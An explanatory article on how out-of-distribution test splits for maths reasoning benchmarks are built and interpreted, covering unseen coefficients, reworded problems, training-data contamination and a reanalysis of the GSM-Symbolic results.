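# Out-of-distribution test splits in reasoning benchmarks: unseen coefficients, unseen formats and irrelevant tokens

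## What an out-of-distribution split measures

An out-of-distribution test split is a set of problems that deliberately differ from those a model was trained on. Researchers use such splits to find out whether the model has learned a method that works on new cases or has memorized its training cases. In an older and easier kind of test, researchers shuffle a single dataset, train the model on most of it and test it on the rest. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, describe how quickly language systems came to do well on these tests. Scores on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 within a year of its release in 2018. Many studies then found that systems with excellent scores failed when the test data differed from the training data in genre, length or even just the wording of the task.

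### Tokens, prompts and GSM8K

A large language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a few digits of a number. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal parameters by training it to predict each next token in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters through further training on a smaller, more specific set, such as several thousand solved maths problems. A few-shot prompt doesn't change the parameters. It places a few solved examples before the question, and the model continues in the same manner. A model's chain of thought is the working it writes out before its final answer.

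Much of the research on reasoning splits starts from GSM8K, OpenAI's collection of grade-school word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had human workers write the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solver has to work out that 8 dozen is 96 cookies, then divide by 16 to get 6 each. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model, which solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

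Replacing the name and the numbers in Beth's problem with variables turns it into a template in which somebody bakes *a* batches of *b* dozen cookies for *n* people and the answer is 12*ab*/*n*. A program can fill in such a template thousands of times. The later benchmark GSM-Symbolic was generated this way from GSM8K problems. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately avoided shared templates in GSM8K. A test problem that only changes the names in a training problem isn't really new, and they expected a score on relatively unique problems to mean more.

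Scoring is automatic and considers only the final answer. By default, the evaluation toolkit EvalScope gives the model four worked examples with chains of thought and tells it to put its answer in a marked box, and a script then extracts the number. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) includes a solution that correctly reaches 5 flowers per daughter but gives 6 as its final answer, which counts as wrong. Cobbe and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which flawed working leads to the right number.

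### A shift in the problems, a shift in the answers

Let *x* stand for a whole problem as the model receives it (for the moment, not for the unknown in an equation) and *y* for the correct answer. The procedure that produces the problems, whether a person or a program carries it out, gives each *x* some probability P(*x*). P(*y*|*x*) is the probability that *y* is the correct answer to *x*; for a sound maths problem it is 1 for one answer and 0 for every other. Together the two make up the distribution:

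P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y*|*x*)

An in-distribution (ID) test uses new problems from the procedure that produced the training problems, so both factors stay the same. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses problems from a procedure that differs in a stated way, and this difference is called the distribution shift. The generalisation gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, so a model that solves 92% of the ID problems and 80% of the OOD problems has a gap of 12 percentage points. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the test's builder has to limit the kind and size of the shift, because no model can generalise to a test that bears no resemblance to its training data.

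Most OOD tests of reasoning aim to change P(*x*) and leave P(*y*|*x*) alone, which is called covariate shift. In concept shift, P(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same text has a different correct answer. For example, the solution to 3*n* + 5 = 26 is 7 in ordinary decimal notation. If every numeral is in base seven, 26 means 2 × 7 + 6 = 20, so 3*n* = 15 and the solution is 5. A model trained on decimal equations that answers 7 has made no mistake unless the prompt includes the new convention. But adding the convention changes the text, so the example becomes a case of covariate shift.

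Hupkes and colleagues call concept shift "label shift" and describe that conversion as a common remedy for it. They use "full shift" for cases where both factors change at once. They also explain that researchers seldom test models on concept shift directly because, if training and test data contradict each other about the same example, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) specifies that covariate shift requires P(*y*|*x*) to be stable. A test builder has to check this for each problem, because an edit intended only to change the wording can also change the correct answer.

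### One equation, changed three ways

Suppose a program writes equations of the form ax + b = c. It picks the coefficient a from 2, 3, 4 and 5, picks b and the solution from the whole numbers 1 to 20, and works out c. That makes 1,600 possible equations. A model trains on a random 1,200 of them, and the other 400 form the ID test, with 3x + 5 = 26 among them. Three OOD versions of that equation could look like this:

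| Version | Problem as the model receives it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ID test | Solve 3x + 5 = 26. | 7 |
| Unseen coefficient | Solve 7x + 5 = 26. | 3 |
| Unseen format | Three times a number, plus five, makes twenty-six. What is the number? | 7 |
| Irrelevant sentence | Solve 3x + 5 = 26. The worksheet has 12 pages. | 7 |

All three shifts change only the problems, so a solver still subtracts 5 and divides. But each shift changes more than its label names. If the new coefficients run from 6 to 9, the right-hand sides reach 200, compared with a maximum of 120 in training. The version in words is longer, and the solver has to turn it into an equation first. The remark about the worksheet is a distractor because it contains a number, 12, that a model might try to use. If a test builder added such remarks to the equations with new coefficients but not to the ID test, the remarks would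 become confounding tokens, and nobody could tell from the two scores whether the new coefficients or the remarks had lowered the score.

Real splits often change many things at once. Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022) designed the OOD split in *Līla* to test the same mathematical skill in other formulations, such as "2+2=?" and "What is two plus two?". For each kind of task, they randomly assigned whole datasets either to training and ID testing or to the OOD test. Models fine-tuned on one task each averaged 0.394 on the ID tests and 0.238 on the OOD tests (on a scale from 0 to 1). A single model fine-tuned on all the tasks averaged 0.480 and 0.448, a much smaller gap. It is hard to say which difference between the datasets produced the single-task models' larger gap, because independent datasets can differ in difficulty and length as well as in wording.

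### How a tie on the ID test can break

Two models trained on the 1,200 equations can get the same score on the 400 test equations even if only one has learned to subtract b and divide by a. The other may have memorized the training equations with their answers and estimate new answers from the most similar ones. For 3x + 5 = 26, it averages the answers to 3x + 5 = 23 and 3x + 5 = 29, which are 6 and 8, and gets the correct answer, 7. This can work for most of the test equations because they are scattered among the training ones. But no training equation begins with 7x. Given 7x + 5 = 26, the first model correctly answers 3, while the second answers 4, the stored answer to 5x + 5 = 25.

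Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on real models in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on sums of two numbers between 0 and 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then held out a square of 441 sums around 50 + 50 in the table of sums and trained on the rest, more than 95% of the data. GPT-2 still did well near the edge of the square, where training sums lay close by, but failed towards the middle. Unfamiliar tokens cannot explain the failure, because every token in the test also occurred in training. When the square was only ten on a side, accuracy returned to 100%, so a held-out region has to be large enough that the model can't rely on nearby training examples.

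When GPT-2 wrote out its addition digit by digit, it still failed, but now on sums that needed a step missing from its training data. It could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, because no training sum had included the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, a rule can rely on memorised facts, provided they are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can cover them. Column addition qualifies because it relies on memorised single-digit sums. They also got models to behave much more like the method-follower. After fine-tuning on 100 sums of up to five digits, in which it recited and applied explicit rules at each step, GPT-3.5 scored over 95% on twelve-digit sums. All of these models are old, and their scores are no guide to current systems, but any model can be tested on the same pair of splits.

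### Six sources of a gap

Reading the result backwards is riskier. A model that relies on stored cases should show a gap if the shift is wide enough, but a gap can have at least six sources:

1. The problems are new in kind, and the model has stored cases but no method that covers them (novelty).
2. The problems take more steps or harder ones, as 97x + 588 = 4,274 does beside 3x + 5 = 26, so that even a solver with a sound method slips more often (greater difficulty).
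3. The prompt contains text with no bearing on the correct answer, which can throw the model off or, in some cases, help it (irrelevant tokens).
4. Rewording or renumbering has left some problems with two readings, with no sensible solution or with a mistake in the answer key (unclear or wrong items).
5. The model solves the problem but writes the answer in a form that the scoring script misreads (answer-extraction errors).
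6. The two scores differ by luck, because each rests on a limited number of problems and often on one attempt at each (sampling noise).

Only novelty bears on whether the model has a method, but the other five sources of a gap can also be substantial. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain a breaking error. If 2% of the problems in a test were broken and 6% in a reworded copy, a flawless solver would show a gap of about 4 points. Luck can also produce a gap, since a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points on a test of 100 problems (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100) and 0.8 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Some of these sources can also raise the OOD score and hide a real weakness, so a gap of zero needs as much scrutiny as a large one. Researchers separate the sources with control sets that change one thing at a time.

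### "Unseen" is often an assumption

In the toy program above, we know exactly what the model trained on. Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves have the fine-tuning set but usually not the pretraining text. With a commercial model, they have neither. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, in datasets of "trillions of tokens". Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance with the Californian and European disclosure rules broad and vague. Even a careful summary by category could not show whether a particular word problem was in the data.

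Companies could instead publish the overlap between their training data and the tests they report. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that 9 of 30 models came with such figures or with open training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and judged that none disclosed the overlap adequately. Downloadable models are seldom better. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without this information, researchers are left with what Hupkes and colleagues call "assumed shift", where they believe that the test differs from the training data but have not verified it.

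When training data can be checked, the assumption that test problems are new to the model often proves wrong. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which are items that pose the same task as a test problem in other words or supply the idea that solves it. The search covered all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data. It found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a collection of competition programming tasks. No standard filter removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates.

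Such duplicates in training data raise scores even on test problems that have no duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning about short stories, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the held-out problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, which suggests that the gain was specific to MuSR, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on that benchmark.

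Overlap between training and test data can widen or narrow a generalisation gap. If the training data contains paraphrases of a public ID test and the OOD problems are new, the ID score is too high and the gap too wide. If the training data also contains problems similar to the OOD ones, the gap narrows, and a model gets credit for handling a coefficient or format that was never new to it. Yu and colleagues call it an open problem how to define a distribution shift for a model with such extensive pretraining. New test material helps for a while. They cite ObjectNet, whose makers took new photographs so that no existing model could have trained on them, and add that later training sets may well include those photographs too.

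## Building a test set with unseen coefficients

A coefficient is unseen only relative to a training range, so the test builder first writes that range down. Take ax + b = c again, with wider ranges than before. The coefficient a runs from 2 to 9, the solution x from 1 to 20 and b from 1 to 50, and a program computes c. That makes 8 × 20 × 50 = 8,000 problems. The largest product ax is 9 × 20 = 180, and the largest right-hand side is 230.

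### A gap inside the range or a step beyond it

The builder then chooses which coefficients to hold out. Removing every problem with a = 7 takes out 1,000 problems and leaves 7,000 for the training set and the ID test. This tests interpolation, because 7 lies between training coefficients. Using values of a from 10 to 99 tests extrapolation, because these values all lie outside the training range. This range provides 90,000 problems, but it also makes the arithmetic harder by raising the largest ax from 180 to 1,980.

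Seven is a good coefficient to hold out. The digit still occurs in training as a value of b, as a solution and inside c, so only its role as a coefficient is new. Dividing an equation with a = 7 by a whole number also never produces a training equation, whereas dividing one with a = 6 often does. For example, halving every number in 6x + 10 = 40 gives 3x + 5 = 20, which is in the training range. Such division simplifies 660 of the 1,000 equations with a = 6.

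Researchers don't all use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in the same way. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) introduced the DeepMind Mathematics dataset of generated school maths questions, whose "interpolation" tests are ordinary in-distribution (ID) tests. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) uses "extrapolation" for a gap inside the range. One of its splits holds out all pairs in which both numbers lie between 32 and 95, the middle of the range. Another holds out the 4,096 pairs whose binary digits differ least from those of one chosen pair. These splits test different things because numbers that are close in value can have very different binary digits. In seven binary digits, for example, 63 is 0111111 and 64 is 1000000.

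Models can fail badly even when the test values fall in a gap inside the training range. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) to find the length of the longest rising sequence within a list, skipping numbers where necessary. The training lists had 4 or 16 numbers and the OOD lists had 10. Models trained only on questions and answers scored 97% on the ID test and 14% on the OOD test. On a path-counting task with training lengths of 20 and 40 and an OOD length of 30, they scored 83% on the ID test and 21% on the OOD test. Greater difficulty probably doesn't explain these drops, because the ID tests included longer problems than the OOD tests. When the training examples included every intermediate step, the OOD scores were 75% on the list task and 81% on the path-counting task.

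### Familiar numbers in new combinations

A test problem can also use coefficients that are individually familiar from training but new in combination. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) examined a transformer that Lample and Charton had trained in 2019 to solve integrals, which means finding a function with a given derivative. In a sample of its training data, 99.4% of the positive integers were between 1 and 100. For each of several simple functions, Welleck and colleagues drew 1,000 new pairs of coefficients from that range, and they checked every answer by differentiating it with a computer algebra program.

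The model never failed on k₁x, where it had to halve the coefficient, or on k₁ ln(k₂x), where it mostly had to copy the coefficients into place. It failed 28.2% of the time on k₁ cos(k₂x), which requires dividing one coefficient by the other, and 45.5% of the time on k₁x⁴², which requires dividing by 43. For instance, it solved 30 cos(39x) but not 17 cos(83x). For coefficients far above 100, where training examples were sparse, failure rates on the functions that need division approached 100%.

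Welleck and colleagues also took validation problems that the model had solved and multiplied each by a whole number from 1 to 100. With ten candidate answers allowed per problem, the model failed on 5.8% of the new versions. Because the originals were chosen from problems it had solved, the fairer comparison is with the ordinary test sets, where its failure rate with ten candidates was between 0.4% and 4.4%. Any split built from problems that a model has already solved will tend to show a drop in accuracy, even if the new versions are no harder than average.

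### Generating problems and checking the answers

Once the ranges are set, a program fills in the template. It should draw the solution first and calculate c last, so that every answer is a whole number. If it drew c at random, only about 23% of the equations with a from 2 to 9 would have a whole-number solution, and under 3% of those with a from 10 to 99. Discarding the rest would skew a toward small values, since about half of the equations with a = 2 would remain but only a ninth of those with a = 9. Saxton and colleagues generated most of their question types backwards from the answer for similar reasons.

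A separate program then recomputes each answer from the finished text. For the toy equation, it reads a, b and c, calculates (c − b)/a and compares the result with the stored solution. Using the finished text means the check can catch mistakes in the template, such as a missing minus sign.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the GSM-Symbolic approach to problems harder than those in GSM8K. Its benchmark, RV-Bench, has 230 short programs that each draw random numbers, compute the answer and write out the question. Half are based on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and half on LeetCode programming exercises rewritten as maths problems. Each program generates five questions, for a total of 1,150. Every model tested did worse with the new numbers than with the originals. On the MATH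 half, accuracy fell from 100% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-R1, from 83.5% to 76.7% for GPT-4o and from 39.1% to 24.5% for the small base model Llama-3.1-8B.

One of the MATH originals has a right triangle with short sides of 10 and 24 and a hypotenuse of 26, and the answer, the cosine of an angle, is 10/26. The program that generates new versions draws both short sides from the whole numbers from 5 to 30, and only 24 of the 676 possible pairs give a whole-number hypotenuse. In nearly all the new versions, the solver therefore has to handle a square root such as √356. Hong and colleagues controlled the size of the numbers by hand and found no significant rise in calculation errors, which counts against harder arithmetic as the main cause of the drop in scores. But competition authors choose numbers that make a problem work out neatly, and random replacements usually lose that advantage. Because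 all the models faced versions of the same 115 originals, this could have lowered every model's score, which makes the drop across all models weaker evidence of memorisation.

### Removing duplicates

A random generator can put the same problem in both the training set and the ID test. Suppose the program draws 5,000 training problems from the 7,000 without a = 7 and allows repeats. About 51% of the problems in a randomly drawn ID test would then also be in the training set, but no problems with a = 7 would be. A model that only memorized its training set would score at least 51% on the ID test and close to zero on the OOD test. The easy solution is to list all 7,000 problems, shuffle the list and split it into a training set and an ID test.

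Larger collections are too big to list. Saxton and colleagues generated 2 million training questions of each type and made sure that any given test question had at most a 1 in 100 million probability of being generated, so at most 2% of test questions would be expected to appear in the training data. They mostly didn't rely on comparing questions as text, because the same question can be worded differently.

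In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared problem texts to find duplicates. They generated the problems with Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that produce reasoning tasks at adjustable difficulty. They removed duplicates from a pool of easy problems before splitting it 80/20 into training and ID test sets. For the OOD test, they generated harder problems from a different random seed and deleted any that also appeared in training. Comparing texts would still miss equivalent equations such as 6x + 10 = 40 and 3x + 5 = 20, so the builder of an equation test should also divide out common factors before looking for matches.

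### Comparing the size of the numbers

Before running any model, the builder compares the splits on everything that a program can count. This is the result for the toy equation, with one more split in the last row that caps the product ax at its old maximum:

| Problems | Number available | Largest ax | c has three or more digits | Score for the best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and ID test (a from 2 to 9, without 7) | 7,000 | 180 | 29% | 5% |
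| a = 7 | 1,000 | 140 | 50% | 5% |
| a from 10 to 99 | 90,000 | 1,980 | 93% | 5% |
| a from 10 to 99, ax at most 180 | 19,100 | 180 | 67% | 24% |

Even a = 7, which lies inside the training range, changes the arithmetic. Seven is larger than the average training coefficient, so three-digit right-hand sides are much more common than in the ID test. The builder can correct for this by comparing the a = 7 score with the score on ID problems that have a = 6 or a = 8, because 48.5% of those have a three-digit right-hand side, almost the same share as with a = 7.

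The ID test has no such neighbours for a from 10 to 99. A control set can keep a between 2 and 9 and let x run up to 220, so the products reach 1,980 with familiar coefficients. If accuracy falls as far on this set as on the new coefficients, the size of the numbers is probably enough to explain the gap. The control isn't perfect, because its answers also go beyond the training range. Another approach is to test several sizes of number. GSM-Ranges does this for word problems, using the six levels of changed numbers described in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025).

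Saxton and colleagues compared question types whose answers had the same distribution of values, so larger answers could not have caused differences in accuracy. Their transformer scored 90% or more when it added and subtracted several numbers, and when it multiplied and divided them, but only around 50% when a question mixed all four operations with brackets. They suspected that the model had learned shallow tricks that don't work when it has to calculate intermediate values.

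### What a guesser would score

In the first three rows of the table, each solution from 1 to 20 is equally common, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right 5% of the time. The cap on ax in the last row makes small solutions more common. With a coefficient of 50, for example, x can only be 1, 2 or 3. Of the 382 pairs of a and x that stay under the cap, 90 have x = 1, so a model that always answered 1 would score 24%. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because a larger coefficient means either a larger product or a smaller solution.

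A skewed distribution of answers can make the new split easier and hide a weakness. For example, a model that solves 60% of the ID problems and guesses the most common answer on the rest would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 62%. If it solves only 50% of the capped split but its guesses are right more often, it would score 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.236 ≈ 62%. The generalisation gap is roughly zero even though the model solves 10 points fewer. A model wouldn't learn to answer 1 from the training data, but a rough habit of giving small answers when a is large compared with c would help it similarly. Drawing equally many problems for each answer removes the advantage. Where that's impossible, the builder can report accuracy for each answer separately.

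Greatest common divisors are strongly skewed in this way. For two large whole numbers drawn uniformly at random, the probability that their greatest common divisor is k is about 6/(π²k²). It is 1 in 61% of cases and 2 in another 15%. A model that recognises only the divisors it can read off the last decimal digits, which works for 2, 5 and products of them, would be right about 84% of the time, although it could identify only 15 of the divisors from 1 to 100.

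*Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) tests its models on uniformly drawn numbers, so plain accuracy would overstate their ability in this way. It therefore also counts how many of the first 100 divisors a model predicts correctly, and the best models got more than 90. These models had trained on a different distribution, in which small numbers and large divisors were both much more common than under uniform drawing. The mismatch was deliberate and helped them learn. A builder therefore has to record the answer frequencies in training as well as in the test.

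### Splits that are harder by design

Many published splits deliberately go beyond the training range, which makes it difficult to tell whether a model fails because the problems are new or because they are harder. Saxton and colleagues included extrapolation tests with larger numbers, more numbers or more operations than in training. Their best model averaged 76% on the interpolation tests and 50% on the extrapolation tests. This 26-point gap does not measure generalisation alone, because the extrapolation tests cover only some of the question types. The results for individual question types are more useful. Models did well at adding larger numbers than they had seen in training but failed completely at adding more numbers at once.

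How well a model handles numbers outside its training range also depends on the task. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) trained models on one range of integers and tested them outside it. The models did poorly at adding the new numbers but came closer to their usual accuracy at finding the largest number in a list. As the paper points out, widening the training range turns extrapolation into interpolation, so whether a test problem counts as one or the other depends on the training range.

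*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has 40 templates, each with its own measure of complexity. Models train on levels 1 and 2 and take OOD tests at higher levels. For greatest common divisors, the measure is the logarithm of the answer, so this split is much like taking *a* from 10 to 99. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Its accuracy rose by 61 points on the ID test and 53 points on the OOD test for logic puzzles, and by 31 and 8 points for geometry. Dziri (2025), in a summary for the research institute Ai2 also titled *OMEGA*, gives average gains of 38 points on the ID test and 19 on the OOD test. On these averages the gap between the two tests widens by 19 points, although Sun and colleagues write that the training narrows it.

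Training on more levels didn't always help. After training on levels 1 to 4, the model solved only 3% of the greatest-common-divisor problems at level 5, the same as before. Sun and colleagues checked whether failures like this happen because a model knows the method but slips in the longer calculation. They used a different model and task, analysing DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions about the rank of a matrix. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of the working to under 40%, and guesses about the final answer replaced it. The remaining calculations became more accurate, so arithmetic slips didn't fully explain the wrong answers on that task.

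Prasad and colleagues took most of the calculation away from the model. Their easy tasks included converting numbers between bases, using numbers from 0 to 1,000, and the hard version used numbers from 2,500 to 10,000. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, on three such tasks. When the model reasoned in words, it scored 57.7% on the ID test and 11.7% on the OOD tests. When it wrote a short program for each problem and a computer ran it, it scored 96.7% and 63.7%. This suggests that much of the failure on harder problems came from carrying out the steps rather than choosing them.

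The OOD figures combine the harder versions with two kinds of task the model had never trained on, counting letters and counting primes, so they don't measure how well it did on larger numbers alone. They are also geometric means, which a single bad result lowers sharply. For example, the geometric mean of 90% and 10% is 30%, while the ordinary average is 50%.

When a model's training data is not public, researchers sometimes have to use difficulty as a proxy for novelty. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) uses easy calculations to estimate interpolation and hard ones to estimate extrapolation, assuming that large numbers, decimals and long expressions are unlikely to occur in the training data. With this definition, the results cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty. In *MathGAP*, Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues (2025) instead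 defined the in-distribution range by the solved examples in the prompt, and generated word problems whose solutions had more steps or used more facts than those examples. Accuracy fell as the problems became more complex, but examples as complex as the test problems were not consistently better than no examples. The range of the examples may therefore have mattered less than what the models had learned in training.

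### The same shift with different training examples

The size of a gap also depends on what the training examples contain. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues generated problems in which the solver has to discover the coefficients. For example, the number of condors is a linear function of the number of cheetahs. There are 6 condors when there is 1 cheetah and 12 when there are 3, and the solver has to find how many there are when there are 5 cheetahs. Writing the relation as condors = K₁ × cheetahs + K₂ gives 6 = K₁ + K₂ and 12 = 3K₁ + K₂. Both coefficients are therefore 3, and the answer is 18. The OOD problems had different numbers of variables and relations, so the shift was in problem structure, not coefficient values.

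Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on these problems. In one version of the shift, the model scored 39% on the ID test and 2% on the OOD test after training on answers alone, and 100% and 96% after training on complete worked solutions. The test problems were the same, but the gap shrank from 37 points to 4. On the other tasks, training on solutions with many steps missing gave worse OOD results than training on complete ones. The 37-point gap is hard to compare with others because a model that scores 39% on the ID test has not learned the task properly, and its gap can't exceed 39 points however badly it generalises.

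### Edits that break the method

A model could pass all the tests on ax + b = c by computing (c − b)/a, without checking whether this formula suits the equation. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) addresses this with simple and hard edits to problems from the MATH collection, both of which change little of the text. The original solution method still works after a simple edit, but it fails after a hard edit, and the new problem takes more advanced skills. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, the original problems all come from level 5, the hardest in MATH.

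In the toy example, the original could be 4x + 9 = 37, with the solution 7. A simple edit changes it to 7x + 9 = 37, and the same steps give 4. A hard edit adds a term on the right, giving 4x + 9 = 37 − 3x. The correct solution is again 4, since 7x = 28, but a model that subtracts 9 from 37 and divides by 4 still gets 7. Whether real models repeat the old answer has to be checked separately. The edit is small and the correct solution needs no larger numbers than before, so harder arithmetic is unlikely to explain a failure.

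Sun and colleagues built two similar splits into OMEGA. In the compositional split, a model trains on two skills separately and is tested on problems that require both. For example, it might practice finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, then be asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In the transformative split, the test problems look like the training problems, but the familiar method fails or becomes impractically long. For instance, a model might learn to find the roots of a cubic by trying fractions, then be tested on x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4, which requires a clever substitution. Reinforcement learning improved the separate skills a lot, but the improvement mostly didn't carry over to the combined problems. On the transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. The exception was a matrix task on which the model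 had done unusually well before training, and there training lowered its accuracy.

A model that has learned the method it trained on can still fail such a test, either because it hasn't learned the other method or because it fails to apply it when the problem calls for it. To tell these apart in the toy example, the builder could add equations with x on both sides that don't resemble any training problem. A model that solves these but answers 7 to 4x + 9 = 37 − 3x can solve this type of equation but has treated this one like the familiar equation it resembles.

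## Changed numbers in GSM-Symbolic: a drop and its reanalysis

If a model knows the method for a word problem, changing the numbers should have little effect on its accuracy. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* by changing the numbers in GSM8K problems. They found that most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the changed problems, and concluded that language models probably imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Two other groups have since reexamined the paper's templates, statistics and results. They found much of the evidence weaker than it had appeared, but did not explain all of the drop.

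### How 100 problems became 5,000

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and turned each into a template. They gave each variable a range and set conditions, such as divisibility, that keep the answer a whole number. A program then filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 variants in 50 sets, each with one new version of every original. The team checked that the original values met the conditions and led to the original answer. They also read ten variants per template and rechecked every problem that fewer than two models had solved.

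Every model saw eight solved examples before each problem. Apart from OpenAI's o1 models, all of them used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The same prompt should then always produce the same answer, so a model's score can change from set to set only because of the new names and numbers. These are the results for five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | 100 originals | Variants: average of 50 sets (standard deviation) | Change in points |
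|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 (3.0) | −7.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 (3.4) | −5.9 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 (3.6) | −11.6 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 (2.9) | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 (1.9) | −0.1 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the originals than on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some GSM8K test problems may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores on the originals. Average scores stayed close to the original ones when only the names were changed, and fell further when only the numbers were changed. They take this as a sign that models match each problem to similar ones from training and copy the steps. They draw the same conclusion from other versions of the benchmark, which add steps or, in GSM-NoOp, an irrelevant remark.

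Mirzadeh and colleagues were also struck by how much the scores varied between the 50 sets. Gemma2-9b's best set was more than 12 points above its worst, although all the sets require the same steps. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, showed that chance alone can produce this much variation. If a model has a 79.1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation for Gemma2-9b-it was 3.0. It can be lower because a model's scores vary less when it nearly always solves some templates and nearly always fails others. The variation is therefore evidence against reasoning only if one assumes, as Mirzadeh and colleagues do in their reply, that an ideal reasoner's score would hardly vary.

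### Larger numbers in the variants

Chance variation between sets can't explain why the average fell, but larger numbers might. The 2025 conference version of *GSM-Symbolic* includes a template based on a problem about counting toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. In the template, the first three numbers range from 5 to 100, the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200.

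The original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie outside these ranges, so the template can't produce the original problem, as Ivanova and colleagues pointed out. If the program draws evenly from the ranges, the total averages about 300 and 87% of the answers have three digits. Checking the original values against the template's conditions would not reveal that they are out of range, because the only condition is that the four kinds of toy add up to the total, and 31 + 8 + 9 + 14 = 62.

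Mirzadeh and colleagues knew that they had widened some number ranges, which they say they did to get enough valid versions of each problem. They tested whether arithmetic could account for the drop. GSM-Symbolic has more three-digit answers than GSM8K and fewer shorter ones, but most answers in both have fewer than five digits. On bare questions such as "What is x plus y?", Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium were almost perfect at addition and subtraction with up to four digits, and very accurate at multiplication and division. Gemma2-9b-it also got 98.9% of the equations in its GSM8K solutions right, and 98.3% of those in its GSM-Symbolic solutions.

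The test on extracted equations is more informative because it covers the calculations the model had to do. If a solution contains four equations and any error makes the answer wrong, then at these rates 0.989⁴ = 95.7% and 0.983⁴ = 93.4% of solutions would be free of arithmetic errors, a difference of 2.3 points. Gemma2-9b-it lost 7.9 points, so errors in its written equations probably explain less than a third of the drop. It is unclear how much they explain for weaker models such as Phi-2. Mirzadeh and colleagues also point to GSM-P2, a version with two extra clauses per problem, where scores are much lower although the numbers are about as large as in GSM-Symbolic. That comparison can't show whether larger numbers contributed to the drop from GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, where the numbers did grow.

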